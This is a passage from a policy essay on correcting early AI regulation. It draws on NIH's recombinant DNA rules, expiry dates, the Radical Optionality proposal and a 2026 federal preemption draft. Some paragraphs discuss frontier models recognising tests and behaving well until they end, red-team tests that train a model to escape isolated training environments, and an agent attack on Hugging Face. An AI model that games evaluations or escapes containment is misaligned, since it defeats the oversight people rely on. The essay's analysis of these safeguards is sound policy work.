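### Why NIH could relax its rules

Morone and Woodhouse consider the most important reason to be that scientists could contain the worst case and test the risk directly. They contrast this with nuclear power. A large study in 1975 put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year, but nobody could check that figure by experiment. Ten years later, the nuclear industry had new studies suggesting that an accident would release far less radioactive material than the 1975 study assumed, while a group of physicists found that some accidents might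 release more. Regulators had no conclusive way to decide which was right.

Three other features of the case helped. NIH's rules were guidelines, so it could revise them four times in five years without asking Congress. Most researchers worked with the same strain of bacteria, so results from one laboratory were useful to all the others. The people subject to the rules wanted them relaxed, so they had a reason to do the safety research.

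That last feature is also the main reason for suspicion. Critics said that scientists had aired their doubts freely until outsiders threatened to regulate them, and then united to protect their shared interests. NIH both funded and regulated the research, so applicants had a reason not to make trouble. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest played some part but doubt that it explains the outcome, because the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role and nuclear power experts kept arguing.

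### Wise precaution or a false alarm

By the 1980s, researchers had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. This record is equally consistent with the view that the precautions were wise and the view that there was never anything to fear. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

The fact that nobody fell ill doesn't show whether containment was necessary, because the outcome would have been the same if the danger had been imaginary. The tests are better evidence. They suggest that most of the feared hazards were very unlikely with K-12, as did its thirty years of safe use in genetics laboratories. But nobody had run the tests in 1974, and when researchers did run them, something went wrong under a few unusual conditions.

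The alarm seems to have been mostly false, but the pause still seems reasonable because it was short, covered only some experiments, and led straight to research that could show whether it was necessary. The later restrictions are harder to judge because some bans lasted for years and nobody has a good estimate of what researchers would have learned from the delayed experiments. Morone and Woodhouse note that critics wanted NIH to test more thoroughly and relax the rules more slowly. Anyone who thinks the hazard was imaginary will say NIH should have relaxed them sooner.

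One false alarm is weak evidence that the next alarm will also be false. But it does show that a field can restrict itself in response to a frightening possibility, then lift most of the restrictions when the evidence justifies it.

### What would justify relaxing an AI rule

The biologists' three questions apply fairly well to a model in training or testing. Officials would want to know whether it can escape its environment, whether it can keep running or copy itself elsewhere, and whether it could do serious damage once out.

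Test results are harder to trust for frontier models than for K-12 because a model, unlike bacteria, may be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends. K-12 also stayed much the same for decades, so a test in 1977 was still informative in 1981. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one could get past a barrier that contained the old one.

A rule about barriers may therefore be easier to relax on good evidence than a rule about models. If several developers used the same published design for an isolated training environment, each failed attempt to escape it would add to a shared record, as experiments with K-12 did. The attempts should include a version of the mouse experiment, in which testers train a model to escape and give it every advantage. If outside teams repeated this test with each new generation of models and the barrier kept holding,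 officials would have a reason to drop some other precaution, such as constant human monitoring.

For the largest risks, the evidence would still resemble the nuclear case. Testers can find out whether a model escapes from a sealed network, but they cannot safely find out what a hostile model would do to the real internet. Officials may have to keep precautions against these risks for a long time without learning whether they are necessary.

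### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable duties

An expiry date puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule, since it ends unless lawmakers renew it. This helps clear out neglected rules, but a useful rule can also lapse because lawmakers neglect to renew it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had a ten-year term. Congress let it lapse during a budget deadlock in the autumn of 2025 and revived it weeks later, and neither event had much to do with whether the law worked. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a later draft bill would extend the law through fiscal year 2035.

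A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while somebody examines it. California's SB 53, for example, requires annual recommendations on updating its definitions, beginning in 2027. Legislators may ignore these recommendations, so a stronger version would let an agency make the change itself, or require it to explain publicly by a set deadline why it would not.

Duties can also rise or fall with test results, as NIH's containment levels did with the estimated hazard. Suppose a developer must train its agents with no network connection. After three runs in which the logs contain no unauthorised contact and an outside team fails to break out of the isolation, it may give agents limited access to approved websites. After any breach, it must return to full isolation. The developer can then benefit from good evidence without waiting for a new law, but it also has an incentive to overlook breaches,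 so someone else should be able to read the logs. A much more capable model should start again at full isolation.

Technical details go out of date fastest, so lawmakers can leave them to an agency. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without amending the Act. By contrast, SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* points out that within months DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the threshold would clearly have become outdated.

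Delegation has limits too. The European Commission can move the threshold but can't make the Act regulate companies instead of models. Agencies also answer to voters less directly than legislators do, and the US Supreme Court has been restricting how much authority Congress can delegate to them.

### Building capacity before setting limits

Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, argue in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) that governments should postpone most limits on AI while preparing to regulate it well. The preparation would include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much better recruitment. These measures would keep governments' options open by giving them more information and staff who could act on it.

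The "radical" part is the spending. Because Winter and Bullock think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, they would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures, even if each had a 95% chance of wasting the money. They are much more reluctant to burden developers. They say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

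They distrust detailed rules written in advance, because governments predict technology badly and rules are hard to remove. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to deal with home taping just before personal computers made most of it obsolete. For foreseeable dangers, they suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agreed with all their recommendations. His support is not very surprising, because he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to send the reports but would face few new restrictions. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, likewise complains that most work on AI governance concerns which rules to adopt, and draws attention to the legal infrastructure behind them.

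One worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that testing and hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the government's treatment of Anthropic.

Winter and Bullock make a strong case for building capacity, but their case for delaying limits is weaker now than it was in April, because the attack on Hugging Face came three months later. More reporting might have revealed the problem sooner, but someone would still have needed a duty to keep the agents contained. A requirement to isolate hacking tests imposes little burden, and officials could withdraw it quickly, so it passes Collingridge's test about as well as a reporting duty does. Winter and Bullock accept that firmer rules could become necessary once serious dangers appear.

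### Three years of federal rules

A draft bill from June 2026 shows how hard it is to design an expiry date well. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, proposed national duties for large frontier developers, including a published safety framework and an outside audit every six months. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which lawyers call preemption. The duties and the preemption would both end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. (The draft was a precursor of the FRONTIER Act.)

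Suppose the President had signed it on 1 January 2027.

| Date | Federal rules | State laws on development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act becomes law | Suspended |
| By 30 June 2027 | Channel for reporting incidents opens | Suspended |
| By 1 January 2028 | Frameworks published and auditors hired; first report to Congress | Suspended |
| By 1 January 2029 | Second report to Congress | Suspended |
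| 1 January 2030 | Duties expire; third report due | Enforceable again |

The first report would be due on the same day as the frameworks, too early to assess how they worked. The third would be due on the day the law expired. Congress would therefore have to base its decision largely on the second report, which could draw on about one year of audits. State laws would also stop applying immediately, up to a year before the main federal duties replaced them.

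The draft's incident reports would be more informative than the states' own. The draft counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, so states could still get some information.

The worst feature of the expiry clause is that it also applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center, then abolish it the day the rules it oversees expire. If Congress renewed the law late, it would lose the staff who understood the evidence. An expiry date suits a costly duty or a restriction on states, but the office that collects the evidence should be permanent.

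Another clause would stop any government from regulating an activity based on information that companies share about it with the Center. This might encourage companies to be frank, but it could also leave officials unable to act on a danger they learned about this way.

### What states could still teach

The draft would mainly preempt the state rules that matter before release. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to deploy. States could still regulate how people use AI products. It is unclear whether they could regulate a developer's internal use of a model, because the preemption section defines "deploy" as making a model available for use and, unlike the rest of the draft, does not mention a third party. A state could argue that giving a model to staff counts as deployment, so state rules on internal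 use survive.

Illinois's annual audits, due to begin in 2028, might never start, and no one would find out what New York's regulators could do with their power to write rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calling states "laboratories of democracy" and three years "a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would double nine times in three years.

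State experiments are less informative for frontier AI than for schools or roads, though, because the same few companies operate everywhere. If a developer reports an incident to New York within 72 hours, California can't learn much from its own 15-day deadline. States are more useful for trying out a new kind of duty, such as an audit, than for comparing two versions of the same duty.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies otherwise have to follow many different ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and its estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI. Most of those laws do not concern frontier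 developers, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's frontier law, so state frontier laws are fairly uniform.

*Radical Optionality* proposes that Congress override state laws only after deciding what should replace them. Congress passed just 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken override could take a long time to correct. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which offered no federal rules in their place. The June draft improved on that ban by including federal rules and an end date.

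In November 2026 Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only state laws that protect people less than it does. States could then test whether stricter rules work, but not whether lighter ones would be enough. Someone would also have to decide which law protects people more when, for example, one sets a shorter reporting deadline and the other covers more incidents.

### Why correction fails

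Even a well-designed review can fail if powerful people benefit from the rule. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major carriers. Most established airlines fought to keep the system, and Congress did not pass a law to remove the controls and set a date for abolishing the Board until 1978.

Frontier AI rules would create similar interests. A large developer that already has a compliance department may not mind a costly rule that keeps out newcomers. Auditors would lose business if Congress dropped the audits, and the June draft would also protect them from most lawsuits. Auditors might be right that the audits are worthwhile, but Congress should not rely mainly on them to judge that.

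Officials have their own reasons to leave a rule alone. As with drug approval, people blame an agency for an accident that follows a relaxed rule, but rarely notice what they lose because of a needless one. Legislators also face a deadline and public demand for action after a disaster, but not in a quiet year. American drug law became stricter after the deaths of 1937 and again after thalidomide.

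Governments sometimes loosen rules for reasons other than evidence. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state made the change before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The original law's main duties had never taken effect, so experience could not have shown that they were too strict. The European Union also postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they applied.

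Lawmakers can help keep early rules correctable by building in off ramps from the start. The Hastings Center's *"Off Ramps Rather than Barricades" in Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes a proposal for gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Researchers would move towards releasing one through a series of checkpoints, each addressing a specific danger, and could turn back at any of them. An AI law could similarly state in advance which results would end a precaution and which would tighten it. An agency that kept the precaution after the evidence met the conditions for ending it would have to explain why and publish an estimate of the losses from the delay.
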